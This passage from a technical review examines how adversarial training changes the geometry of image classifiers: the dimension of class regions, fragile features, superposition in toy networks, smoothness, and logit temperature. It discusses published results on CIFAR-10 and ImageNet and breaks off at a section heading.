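For a well-trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, fewer than 72 random directions were enough for every class, so each class region had more than 3,000 dimensions.

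Subtracting is exactly right for flat objects such as lines and planes. To justify it for irregular regions, Fort and colleagues use Gaussian width. They first project the region onto a sphere of radius 1 around the starting image, as if marking every direction in which the region is visible from there. If S is this set of directions, its Gaussian width is

$$w(S) = \mathbb{E}_{g}\Big[\max_{s \in S}\ g\cdot s\Big]$$

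where g is a random vector whose coordinates are independent normal values with variance 1. The calculation picks a random g, finds the direction in S that goes farthest along it, and averages the result over many choices of g. If S contains every direction within an n-dimensional flat space, the width is about √n, so its square counts dimensions. A theorem by Yehoram Gordon, from 1988, says that a random d-dimensional slice will probably miss S if w(S)² is well below D − d. The smallest slice that reliably hits the region therefore has about D − w(S)² dimensions.

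A solid ball shows how the random-slice method differs from the participation ratio. For a full-dimensional ball of radius r whose centre is at distance L, w(S)² is about D(r/L)². With D = 3,072, this gives an effective dimension of about 768 when L = 2r and 192 when L = 4r, while the participation ratio is 3,072 in both cases. The random-slice method therefore gives a higher number to a region that is larger or closer.

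The two papers also studied different networks and different kinds of robustness:

| | Fort and colleagues | Salvatore and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for a class region | Mostly 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Measure | Random slices | Participation ratio and nearest neighbours |
| Networks in the CIFAR-10 robustness comparison | WideResNets of 11 widths, 15 runs each | 18 networks from a leaderboard |
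| Kind of robustness | Random noise and common image corruptions | Worst-case attacks with a budget of 8/255 |
| Trend with greater robustness | Higher dimension | Lower dimension |

Fort and colleagues list no adversarially trained networks. They trained their WideResNets with AutoAugment, which edits the training images in automatically chosen ways, and tested them with random noise and 15 kinds of corruption. Such networks can cope with noise and still have almost no resistance to attacks. Width may also explain part of the finding, because it varied across the comparison and wider networks had higher-dimensional regions.

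This removes the direct contradiction. Among standard networks, those that learn better may have regions with a dimension slightly closer to the maximum of 3,072, while adversarial training makes the dimension much lower. Applied to adversarially trained networks, the random-slice method might give results that agree with those of Salvatore and colleagues, since it gives a low number for confident regions that are far away. Neither paper includes that measurement, so the agreement is only a guess.

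Other results from 2022 count against treating low dimension as good in itself. Networks trained on randomly shuffled labels or on fewer images had lower-dimensional regions than networks trained normally, and those trained on shuffled labels failed completely on new images. Midway through training, high-confidence regions were hard to find and the measured dimension was low, but it rose again towards the end. A network that is poorly trained or unsure can therefore have a low dimension, and neither condition makes it robust.

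Averaging the probabilities of several independently trained networks was an exception to the general trend, because it improved performance but lowered the dimension of the class regions. Fort and colleagues explain that the average is high only where the networks' regions overlap, so the constraints from each network add up. Averaging also lowers confidence wherever the networks disagree, which again makes it hard to separate the shape of a region from the threshold that defines it.

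### A region can be full-dimensional and still be robust

In the strict mathematical sense, every non-empty class region in these studies has the full 3,072 dimensions, whatever the training method. This is because a network's probabilities change continuously with the input. If an image's probability for a class is above 0.9, so is that of every image close enough to it, in any direction.

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) models the images of each class as a low-dimensional surface. To resist every attack of size ε, a classifier has to be right everywhere within ε of that surface. These points form a tube around the surface, with as many dimensions as the whole input space. A perfectly robust cat region therefore could not have only 20 dimensions in the strict sense, because it must include every small alteration of every cat image.

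This does not refute Salvatore and colleagues, because their measures depend on how variance is distributed across directions. Suppose the images of a class vary in 10 directions, with a variance of 19 in each. Adding uniform noise of up to 8/255 in either direction to every pixel value adds a variance of 0.00033 in each of the 3,072 directions, which raises the participation ratio from 10 to only 10.1. A robust region can therefore be full-dimensional in the strict sense and still have a participation ratio close to that of natural images. The claim that robust networks need low-dimensional regions must then mean that the regions are long in a few directions and thin in the rest.

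Volume is the more usual way to explain why regions are close to everything. In high dimensions, most of a space lies near any set that takes up at least half of it, a phenomenon called concentration of measure. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, restate a theorem by Shafahi and colleagues that applies this to classifiers. Take any class that the network assigns to less than half of all possible images. The probability that a random example of the class is either already misclassified or within a distance ε of a different label is at least

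$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

U is the highest density of the class, relative to images spread evenly over the whole space. Distance is Euclidean, so an attack that changes every value by 8/255 has an ε of 1.74. If the examples are evenly spread, U is 1 and the bound exceeds 99.999 per cent. No training method can avoid this bound, and the formula does not include the dimension of the class region.

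The bound is almost uninformative for real images, however. If U is a million, the bound falls below zero, and in 3,072 dimensions, confining a class to a cube with sides 0.45 per cent shorter is enough to produce that density. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues compared the same images at several resolutions and found that the space occupied by each class shrinks exponentially as the number of pixels grows. Real images thus violate the theorem's assumptions, but attacks still became easier at higher resolutions. The researchers leave open whether the geometry of the data or the architecture of the networks is the cause.

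Natural images vary in few directions, and Haldar and colleagues argue that ordinary training therefore hardly constrains how a network responds to changes in the others. For a two-layer network, under simplifying assumptions about the data, they prove that weaker attacks can change a label as the number of unused directions grows. This geometric explanation of adversarial vulnerability does not involve the volume or dimension of class regions. If it is right, adversarial training would help by making the network less sensitive in the unused directions. Its class regions would then lie farther from other images, and any fall in their participation ratio would be a consequence.

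### Measuring the boundary without a threshold

The boundary between two classes is where their scores are equal, so finding it doesn't require choosing a confidence level. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured its distance from 100 CIFAR-10 test images. For each image they searched for the shortest change that alters the label, then for the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on for up to 50 directions. They also tried 100 random directions within each of the resulting subspaces to see whether the boundary stays close between the directions they had found.

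For both kinds of training, the distance to the boundary grows smoothly and slowly as more directions are added. Adversarial training moved the boundary farther away, made it flatter, and made its distance more uniform across directions. This supports the part of the hypothesis that says robust networks keep wrong classes farther away. Rescaling a network's confidence could not have produced these changes.

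The evidence from Paiton and colleagues gives less support to the idea that the distance comes from a loss of dimensions. Adversarial training usually increased the variety of wrong classes they found in these 50 directions. For deer, the entropy of the wrong labels rose from 1.41 to 1.98, and it rose for every other class except birds and ships. If the regions of other classes had come to extend in only a few directions, we might expect a search from a given image to reach fewer of them. But 50 directions are a small part of 3,072, and we can infer little about the shape of a region from its nearest boundary. The result fits equally well with regions that have become smaller or more distant while keeping most of their dimensions.

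## The explanation that training discards fragile features

Another explanation for a fall in dimension concerns the training data rather than the shape of class regions. Images contain many faint patterns that help predict the label, and a network trained in the standard way uses any that reduce its error. An attacker can reverse the faintest ones with a small perturbation, so adversarial training makes the network stop relying on them. If each pattern had its own direction in the network, it then uses fewer directions.

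Experiments support the claim that standard networks rely on fragile patterns and that adversarially trained networks rely on them less. There is much less evidence that using fewer patterns leads to fewer dimensions. None of the main studies behind this explanation measured the effective dimension of a layer's activations, and a network can drop most of its features with almost no change in effective dimension.

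### What makes a feature fragile

The standard definitions come from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is useful if it agrees with the label on average. A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker can reverse that agreement within the budget:

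$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] > 0 \quad\text{but}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] < 0$$

Suppose the first average is 0.1 and the attacker can shift f by 0.2 in either direction. The second average is then −0.1, so under attack the feature points to the wrong class. If a smaller budget limited the shift to 0.05, the feature would remain useful, so fragility depends on the budget as well as on the feature.

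### A linear classifier drops features weaker than the budget

The account works exactly as described in a linear classifier, which adds up weighted inputs and predicts the sign of the total. Let input i have an average value of μᵢ when y = +1 and −μᵢ when y = −1. The margin is y times the weighted total, so it is positive when the prediction is right. An attacker who can change every input by up to ε moves each one against its weight, which lowers the margin by ε|wᵢ| per input. If the weights are non-negative, the average worst-case margin is

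$$\sum_i w_i\mu_i - \varepsilon\sum_i |w_i| = \sum_i w_i(\mu_i - \varepsilon)$$

Any weight on an input with μᵢ below ε lowers this sum, so the best weight for that input is zero.

The comparison fixes the sum of the squared weights at 1, since otherwise doubling every weight would double the margin. The best weights under standard training are then proportional to μᵢ. Under attack, they are proportional to μᵢ − ε where this is positive, and zero elsewhere. The example in this table has one strong input with a mean of 1, a hundred weak inputs with a mean of 0.1, and an attack budget ε of 0.2. The accuracies assume that each input also has independent normal noise with a variance of 1.

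| | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the strong input | 0.707 | 1 |
| Weight on each weak input | 0.071 | 0 |
| Average margin, clean | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| Average margin, attacked | −0.14 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy, clean | 92% | 84% |
| Accuracy, attacked | 44% | 79% |

On clean data, the weak inputs together supply half of the standard classifier's margin, and the strong input supplies the other half. Under attack, the weak inputs subtract 0.71 from the margin while the strong input adds only 0.57. Dropping the weak inputs lowers clean accuracy by 8 points and raises accuracy under attack by 35 points.

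Whether the dimension falls depends on where it is measured. If a hidden layer has one unit for each weighted input, the effective rank of the variation within a class falls from 20 to 1, and κ falls from 91 to 1. If all the weighted inputs feed a single unit, the dimension is 1 before and after, even though the classifier has dropped the same hundred inputs.

Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, proved a related result about single training steps. It covers one-layer classifiers with a convex loss, and groups of inputs that are independent of the others once the label is known. Let aᵢ be the average of y times input i, which is μᵢ in the example. Let ḡ′ be the average slope of the loss, which is never negative. If every weight in a group S is zero, the expected change to each weight is ḡ′aᵢ. Otherwise, the average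 expected change over the group satisfies

$$\overline{\Delta}_S \le \overline{g'}\,(a_S - \varepsilon)$$

Here a_S is the group's average strength, with larger weights counting for more. Δ̄_S is positive when the weights are growing away from zero and negative when they are shrinking.

For a weak input in the example, the bound on the expected change in a non-zero weight is −0.1ḡ′, so training pushes the weight back towards zero. When the weight is exactly zero, the expected change is +0.1ḡ′, so the weight hovers near zero instead of settling there. For the strong input, the bound is +0.8ḡ′, so its weight can grow.

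Chalasani and colleagues looked for a similar effect in trained classifiers by measuring how much each input contributed to a prediction. They used the Gini index to score how unevenly these contributions were spread. The index runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a few inputs contribute most. They also trained comparison models with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which the attack introduces in the linear case.

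For a linear classifier of spam emails, adversarial training raised the index by 0.17 and the weight penalty raised it by 0.15. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised it by 0.081 and the penalty by only 0.022. Chalasani and colleagues conclude that the concentration in deep networks does not necessarily come from sparse weights. The concentration also does not imply a low dimension over the whole data set, because a network could rely on a few pixels in each image but on different pixels in different images.

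### Useless features and Euclidean attacks

Adversarial training can also discard a feature because it was never informative. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Helps Transfer Learning via Better Representations*, analysed a two-layer linear network. The first layer turns p inputs into r values shared by several tasks, and the second combines those values separately for each task. They assumed that only about s of the p inputs matter for a given task.

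With n examples for each of T tasks, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, their bounds on the error in the shared representation are

$$\text{standard: } r\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}} + \sqrt{\tfrac{p}{nT}}\Big) \qquad\qquad \text{adversarial: } r\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}} + \sqrt{\tfrac{s^2}{nT}}\Big)$$

Adversarial training that limits the change to each input therefore has the better guarantee when s² is much smaller than p. The proof works because this training helps remove redundant features, which in this model are inputs that have a true mean of zero and look predictive only because the sample is finite. The budget has to exceed that sampling error, and adversarial training then removes inputs that standard training would have kept by mistake.

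These inputs are spurious, so removing them should not lower accuracy on new clean images. Removing fragile but informative inputs, like the weak ones in the earlier example, usually does lower it. The theorem also illustrates that dropping inputs need not change the dimension. Deng and colleagues fix r in advance, so the representation has r dimensions however many inputs the first layer ignores.

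Whether adversarial training removes weak inputs completely depends on how the budget limits the attack. If the budget limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation instead of the change to each input separately, the attack lowers the margin by ε times the length of the weight vector. When that length is fixed at 1, every choice of weights loses the same margin, so the best weights are those of standard training and no input is removed. Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024) study a broader class of linear problems with attacks of this type in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*. For small budgets, they approximate adversarial training by a penalty on the length of the weight vector, and they note that this penalty does not favour zero weights.

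A Euclidean attack can still make a classifier rely less on fragile inputs. Ilyas and colleagues analysed two normally distributed classes with opposite means and a shared covariance matrix Σ. The training in their model estimates both, and the classifier divides each mean by the estimated variance when the inputs are independent. For small enough budgets, adversarial training leaves the means correct but replaces the covariance by

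$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac12\Sigma + \tfrac1\lambda I + \sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma + \tfrac14\Sigma^2}$$

where I is the identity matrix, and a larger budget generally corresponds to a smaller λ. Take one input with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and another with a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01. The standard classifier weights them 1 and 10. It gives the faint input a large weight because that input is so consistent. With λ = 10, the estimated variances rise to 1.19 and 0.137, and the weights become 0.84 and 0.73.

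Neither weight is zero, but a layer that held the two weighted inputs separately would still lose a dimension by most measures. Within a class, the variances of its two units would fall from 1 each to 0.70 and 0.005, and the participation ratio would fall from 2 to 1.02. A network's measured dimension can therefore fall when training shrinks its fragile features without discarding them.

### Data sets with only robust or only non-robust features

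To test whether image classifiers rely on non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues built altered training sets. They made a "robust" version of CIFAR-10 as follows:

1. Train a network adversarially, and take its penultimate-layer activations as its features.
2. For each training image, choose a starting image at random, without regard to the label.
3. Adjust the starting image until its activations nearly match those of the original image.
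4. Give the result the original image's label.

Features that the adversarially trained network ignores come from the random starting image, so they should no longer predict the label. Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new network on these images in the standard way, with no attacks. It was accurate on the original test images and had substantial robust accuracy. As a control, they repeated the procedure with the features of a standard network, and the resulting classifier was accurate but had almost no robustness. Both results also held when the new network had a different architecture from the one that supplied the features.

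For the opposite test, they altered each image slightly so that a standard network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then labeled it with that class. A picture of a dog still looked like a dog to a person but was now labeled "cat". In one version they chose the new class at random, and in the other they used a fixed rule, such as labeling every dog "cat". They trained new networks on these images and tested them on unaltered images with the correct labels. The second column is for a data set made from a subset of ImageNet.

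| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The result for the fixed rule is more convincing, although the accuracy is lower. With random labels, the attack may make some robust features agree slightly with the new label, and a network could learn from those. Under the fixed rule, every image labelled "cat" has the robust features of a dog, so a network that learned them would misclassify the test images. An accuracy of 43.7 per cent, where guessing would give 10, must therefore come largely from non-robust features. These features help to classify new images, so they are not accidents of the training sample.

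The robust data set also shows that changing which features predict the label can make a network more robust, even without training on attacked images. It does not show that the remaining features have fewer dimensions, because Ilyas and colleagues did not count dimensions and their method copies everything in the robust network's penultimate layer, whatever its dimension. That dimension need not be low, since the adversarially trained network in *The Easy Path to Robustness* had the higher κ.

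Non-robust features also do not explain every successful attack. Ilyas and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that carry no generalisable features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular network's weights. Adversarial training has to correct these errors too, and might do so by moving a decision boundary without dropping any feature.

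### Less information in a representation that keeps the image

If adversarial training discards features, the representations it produces should contain less information about the image. Terzi, Achille and colleagues found in *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability* (2021) that this is true in one sense but not in another.

Their measure is Fisher information, which describes how strongly a representation responds to small changes in the image. It takes the form of a matrix with one eigenvalue for each direction of change. For a small perturbation δ of length ε, the largest possible change in the distribution of the representation z is approximately

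$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert = \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(z\mid x+\delta)\,\Vert\,p(z\mid x)\big) \approx \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\,\lambda_1$$

where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue. Training that penalises this change therefore reduces the response in the most sensitive direction. Random noise would penalise only the average over all directions, which can stay small while a few directions remain very sensitive.

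A trained network normally gives the same activations each time it sees an input, so its representation has no distribution of this kind. Terzi and colleagues therefore consider the information that would survive small random changes to the weights, similar to the noise in training. They call this the effective information and argue that adversarial training lowers it. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, they also found that the weights contained less information about the training data as the budget grew.

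Yet the activations of robust networks contain enough information to reconstruct the input image. Terzi and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted it until its activations matched those of a photograph, which produced a recognisable copy. This works even for images unlike the training data. They propose that details irrelevant to the label remain in the activations, but in a form that the classifier does not use. They also found that simple classifiers did better on new tasks when built on robust representations rather than standard ones, provided the tasks differed enough from the original. This suggests that the robust networks had kept features they did not need for the original task.

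These results count against a literal reading of "discards". If an image can be reconstructed from a representation, the representation must still vary with most of what distinguishes one image from another. Fisher information can also fall while the dimension rises. Suppose a representation responds to three input directions with eigenvalues of 100, 1 and 1, and training cuts the first to 2. The sum of the eigenvalues falls from 102 to 4, but their participation ratio rises from 1.04 to 2.67. These eigenvalues describe sensitivity to the input, not the variance of activations over a set of images, so neither ratio measures the layer's effective dimension.

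### Superposition

Feature directions can overlap, although the account so far treats each feature as if it had its own direction. Overlap occurs when a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. Activating one feature then slightly activates others. This interference is usually small if few features are active at once, but an attacker can nudge many overlapping features together so that their small effects add up. For example, if fifty features each overlap a target by 0.1 and the attacker raises each by 0.02, the target moves by 0.1.

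*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) and *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) both link this interference to adversarial examples, and the first includes a brief trial of adversarial training. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) provides the most direct test of whether adversarial training reduces superposition.

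They used a small network that compresses 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then tries to reconstruct them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad \hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The 100 columns of W are the features' directions in the hidden layer. A feature that the network represents well has a column of length about 1, and one that it ignores has a column near zero, so the sum of the squared lengths is roughly the number of represented features. Dividing this sum by 20 gives the number of features per dimension. A network that represents 60 features scores about 3, and any score above 1 means superposition.

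Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition by varying how often each feature was zero. Rarer features interfere less, so the network can pack in more of them. They trained 30 networks, with each feature active between 10 and 100 per cent of the time. Their attack took one gradient step, limited to a Euclidean length of 10 per cent of the average input's length. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack. The main exception was when features shared a dimension in opposite pairs, because activating one feature pushes the other below zero and the ReLU removes the error.

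They then trained new networks on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. When features were equally rare, these networks represented fewer features per dimension than standard networks and were harder to attack. In the networks whose overlaps they examined, the average interference between features was about twice as high in the standard network as in the robust one. Robust networks were often harder to attack than their level of superposition would predict, so the number of features per dimension cannot fully explain their robustness.

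Nobody knows the true features of an image network, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition in ImageNet networks indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to reconstruct a layer's activations from a small number of learned features. With 8, 16 or 32 features active at a time, the reconstruction error was lower for more robust networks. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as less superposition and could think of no other change that would lower the error. But a lower effective dimension might also lower it, because a few features can reconstruct activations more accurately when most of the variance lies in a few directions. The result may therefore be evidence that the activations of more robust networks have a lower effective dimension, but only measuring the same layers' covariance could confirm this.

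They call the network a ResNet-18, but the layer widths they list, from 256 to 2,048, are those of a ResNet-50. They also found that PGD raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, as would be expected from interference. A one-step attack raised it only to 128.

### Which features the toy networks drop

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tried to explain the reduction using the same small network and the same kind of attack. The proposed explanation is that adversarial training makes the network drop non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to represent and therefore less superposition. Elimadi trained one standard and one adversarially trained network at each of four sparsity levels, with features equal to zero 78, 80, 88 and 90 per cent of the time, and counted a feature as dropped if its column of W was shorter than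 0.01.

The adversarial networks had lower superposition and dropped more features at all four levels. This replicates Gorton and Lewis's finding within this range, which Elimadi chose because the effect appears there. When features were zero 70 per cent of the time or less, both kinds of network dropped most features, and at 98 per cent or more both kept them all. Adversarial training therefore does not always lower the number of represented features.

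These data had no features designated as robust or non-robust in advance, so Elimadi created a second data set with 30 robust and 70 non-robust features, multiplying the values of the robust ones by 6 and the others by 0.2. The adversarial network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at every sparsity level. At the two highest levels, the standard network kept all 100 features, so adversarial training removed the 70 even though the network had room for them.

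Elimadi proposes that the network drops non-robust features because each one it tries to reconstruct gives the attacker a way to increase the loss, and because these features overlap harmfully with the rest. In the adversarially trained networks, the dropped features had higher average interference than the retained ones. The retained features tended to form opposite pairs, which Gorton and Lewis had found to be less vulnerable.

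A calculation for one feature supports the first cause. Suppose a feature has the value a, the network reconstructs a fraction g of its input, and the attacker can shift that input by δ. The worst reconstruction error is

$$a(1-g) + g\delta = a - g(a - \delta)$$

for g between 0 and 1. Full reconstruction is best if a is larger than δ, and ignoring the feature is best if a is smaller. Because half of the training loss comes from clean inputs, the network should ignore the feature completely only if δ is more than twice a. When features are zero 80 per cent of the time, the budget in Elimadi's data comes to about 1.3. The non-robust features never exceed 0.2, while the robust ones are between 4.8 and 6 when active. The exact split into 70 and 30 is therefore what the design should produce.

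The same calculation shows why the result may not carry over to classifiers. The toy network must reproduce every feature separately, so even a Euclidean attack can force a choice between keeping a feature and dropping it. A linear classifier under such an attack could keep all its inputs, as in the earlier example. The toy task also has no labels, so its non-robust features are faint inputs rather than faint patterns that predict a class. Elimadi acknowledges that the data only approximate the original definition and proposes testing real networks with sparse autoencoders.

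The evidence for the second cause is weaker. Elimadi rescaled the columns of W to length 1 before computing interference. A dropped feature's column was shorter than 0.01 before rescaling, so its direction may reflect little more than what was left over from training. Interference measured after features have been dropped also cannot show that interference caused them to be dropped. The last step in the explanation, from fewer features to less superposition, is close to true by definition, because the measure of superposition adds up the squared lengths of the columns and the dropped columns contribute almost nothing.

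### Fewer features need not mean fewer dimensions

Elimadi's data illustrate how the number of features can fall without reducing the dimension of the activations. A feature's variance grows with the square of its scale, so each robust feature has 900 times the variance of a non-robust one. Together, the 70 non-robust features account for less than 0.3 per cent of the input variance. If the columns of W are about equally long, these features' share of the variance in the hidden layer is similarly small. Dropping them would then barely change the participation ratio or κ, provided that the remaining columns kept their directions. The 30 remaining features would also outnumber the 20 hidden units, so they could still occupy every dimension.

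Dropping a feature can even raise the effective dimension. A network can amplify a pattern that is faint in the image into large activations, as the linear classifier did with a weight of 10. Suppose one fragile feature has a variance of 90 in some layer and ten robust features have a variance of 1 each. Dropping the fragile feature raises κ from 6 to 10 and the participation ratio from 1.2 to 10.

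A trained classifier can also combine many features before the layer that researchers usually measure, the penultimate one. Under neural collapse, that layer's features occupy about nine dimensions in a ten-class network, however many patterns the network uses to recognise each class. Measuring the layer in that state would not reveal the loss of fragile features, which may partly explain why the PGD networks in *Adversarial Feature Desensitization* had slightly higher dimension counts than standard ones on the two CIFAR sets. However, that study measured test images, on which collapse is incomplete, so a large loss of dimensions should still have been visible. Earlier layers would provide a better test, but few studies have measured their dimension.

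The drop in dimension that Duan and colleagues found in few-shot learning fits this explanation better, but using more training examples per class restored the lost dimensions with little loss of robustness. If the explanation is right, the recovered dimensions must have encoded mostly robust features, which nobody has checked.

Superposition also complicates the idea that low dimension causes robustness. Packing the same features into fewer dimensions would make them overlap more, and the evidence from the toy networks suggests that more overlap generally makes a network easier to attack.

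## Explanations from smoothness, confidence and incomplete fitting

Adversarial training could change a network's measured dimension even if the network kept every feature it had. It might make the network respond less to small changes in an image, lower its confidence, leave it with a looser fit to its training data, or force it to represent a more complicated boundary. These explanations imply different things for parameters, activations and class regions:

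| Explanation | Parameters (curvature count) | Activations | Class regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness | Down if the loss also flattens, otherwise no change | Down if the spread within classes shrinks most | Farther from other images, so down when measured from noise |
| Lower confidence | Up or down | No change | Smaller, so down when measured from noise |
| Incomplete fitting | Unclear | Up | Down |
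| More complex boundary | Up | Up, at least in the middle layers | No clear direction |

### Smoothness and flat losses

A network is smooth around an image if small changes to the image cause only small changes in its output. TRADES directly trains networks to be smooth. Dapello and colleagues found that inside PGD-trained networks, the activations for perturbed versions of one image also stayed close together from layer to layer.

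The effect on dimension depends on how the activations contract. If they all shrink by half, none of the scale-free measures change. The measures can fall if only the spread within each class halves and the differences between class means stay the same. In an example with nine directions between classes with a variance of 10 each and 503 directions within classes with a variance of 0.05 each, this cuts the smaller variances to 0.0125. The participation ratio falls from 14.7 to 10.3, the effective rank from 37 to 15, and κ from 397 to 127, although the activations still vary in all 512 directions.

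Smoothness can also raise the dimension of the responses around a single image, as in the earlier Fisher information example, if training weakens the strongest responses most.

Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023), in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, proved a bound that links smoothness to the parameters. They measure sharpness, S, by the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, so a flat loss has a low S. They measure sensitivity by the largest change in output per unit of change in the input, averaged over the n training inputs, and call this the maximum local sensitivity (MLS). The bound is

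$$\mathrm{MLS} \;\le\; \lVert W\rVert_2\, \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\lVert x_i\rVert^2}}\;\sqrt{S}$$

where W is the first layer's weight matrix and ‖W‖₂ is the most that it can stretch an input. The proof relies on the fact that the first layer multiplies weights by inputs, so a change in either has a similar effect on the output:

1. Let J be the derivative of the network's output with respect to the first layer's result, Wx.
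2. The output's gradient with respect to the first-layer weights has size ‖J‖‖x‖, and its gradient with respect to the input is JW, which has size at most ‖J‖‖W‖₂.
3. The sensitivity to the input is therefore at most ‖W‖₂/‖x‖ times the sensitivity to the weights.
4. With a squared-error loss of zero on the training data, S is the average squared sensitivity to all the weights. Averaging step 3 over the training inputs gives the bound.

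The bound assumes a squared-error loss close to zero on the training data and perturbations small enough for a linear approximation. Most image classifiers are trained with cross-entropy. Chen and colleagues cite work by Granziol showing that large weights can make that loss look deceptively flat. They therefore computed sharpness as if the loss were squared error when they analysed 181 pretrained vision transformers.

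The bound has two further limitations when applied to the dimension of representations. Chen and colleagues derive a version for the penultimate layer, but it is useful only if the layer has no more features than there are classes, so it does not constrain the features of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, which has 512 features and ten classes. They also explain that sharpness does not bound the participation ratio of the responses around an image, because sharpness limits only the size of those responses.

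In experiments on a VGG-11 network trained on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates gave a flatter loss and lower sensitivity, which supports the claim that flatness leads to smoothness. Adversarial training reduces sensitivity directly, so this explanation would need smoothness to lead to flatness, and it does not always do so. Suppose a linear model has to output 1 for the input (1, 1). The weights (2, −1) and (0.5, 0.5) both do this exactly. An attack that changes each coordinate of the input by ε can move the first model's output by 3ε but the second's by only ε. The Hessian depends only on the input, so it is the same for both models, and so is the curvature count.

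AWP also flattens the loss, so the bound fits networks trained with AWP better than those trained with attacked images alone. Flatness is also an unreliable guide to robustness. Khachaturov and Mullins justify their own measure by noting that earlier ones, including one based on gradient flatness, had proved inadequate.

### Lower confidence

Logits are a classifier's final scores before it converts them to probabilities. *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues, 2021) compared the logits of standard and adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with three training runs of each. The adversarially trained networks had lower maximum logits and smaller gaps between the two largest logits. Many of their gaps were close to zero, and few were larger than five.

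Dividing every logit by a constant, the temperature T, shows what lower confidence does on its own. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes how to do this to a trained network without changing its weights. With two classes and a gap of g in favour of the correct one, the probability of the correct class and the curvature of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the gap are

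$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g/T}}, \qquad \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial g^2} = \frac{p(1-p)}{T^2}$$

These are the values at two temperatures:

| | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence at a gap of 1 | 73% | 62% |
| Confidence at a gap of 5 | 99.3% | 92.4% |
| Curvature at a gap of 1 | 0.197 | 0.059 |
| Curvature at a gap of 5 | 0.007 | 0.018 |
| Gap needed for 90% confidence | 2.20 | 4.39 |

Doubling the temperature reduces the curvature at a gap of 1 and increases it at a gap of 5. It halves the logits' sensitivity to the weights, which divides the curvature by four, but it also raises p(1 − p), and for gaps above about 3.3 that rise is more than fourfold. The overall effect depends on how many images have small gaps. If 5 per cent of images have a gap of 1 and the rest a gap of 5, the average curvature rises from 0.016 to 0.020. If 10 per cent have a gap of 1, it falls from 0.026 to 0.022.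 Lower confidence could therefore either contribute to the fall in Hessian effective dimension that Khachaturov and Mullins report or partly hide it.

A higher temperature shrinks the region where the model is confident of a class. Suppose the gap is 5 at one point in input space and falls by the square of the distance from that point. The region with at least 90 per cent confidence is then a ball with a radius of 1.67 at T = 1 and 0.78 at T = 2. The ball extends equally in every direction at both temperatures, so its true participation ratio does not change. But a search that starts from noise, like the one Salvatore and colleagues used, has to travel farther to reach the smaller ball, which can lower the measured ratio. The activations do not change, because the temperature is applied after them.

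Adversarial training does more than raise the temperature. It also changes which images a network is most confident about, which a change of temperature cannot do when there are two classes. Seguin and colleagues ranked the test images in each class by confidence. For 11.8 per cent of the images, the ranks from a standard and a robust network differed by more than half the length of the ranking, compared with 1.1 per cent for two robust networks. The robust networks were more confident about images of objects on plain backgrounds.

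Low confidence also does not seem to be enough for robustness. Seguin and colleagues trained new networks to copy a robust network's logits on clean images, and the new networks inherited some of its robustness. When they kept the largest logits but shuffled or averaged the others, even slight changes reduced the inherited robustness, and some removed it entirely. So both a robust network's confidence in its answer and its ranking of the wrong classes matter.

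Temperature can also distort the measurement of robustness. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax* (2025) reports that training at a high temperature gives a network "enormous robustness" against gradient-based attacks. A network trained at T = 10 might learn logit gaps of 50, giving a confidence of 99.3 per cent at that temperature. At T = 1, its confidence is so close to 100 per cent that the gradient rounds to zero in ordinary computer arithmetic, so the attack has no direction in which to change the input. The same network could be easy to fool if attacked at T = 10. A correlation between dimension and robust accuracy is therefore hard to interpret if the networks differ greatly in confidence.

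### Incomplete fitting

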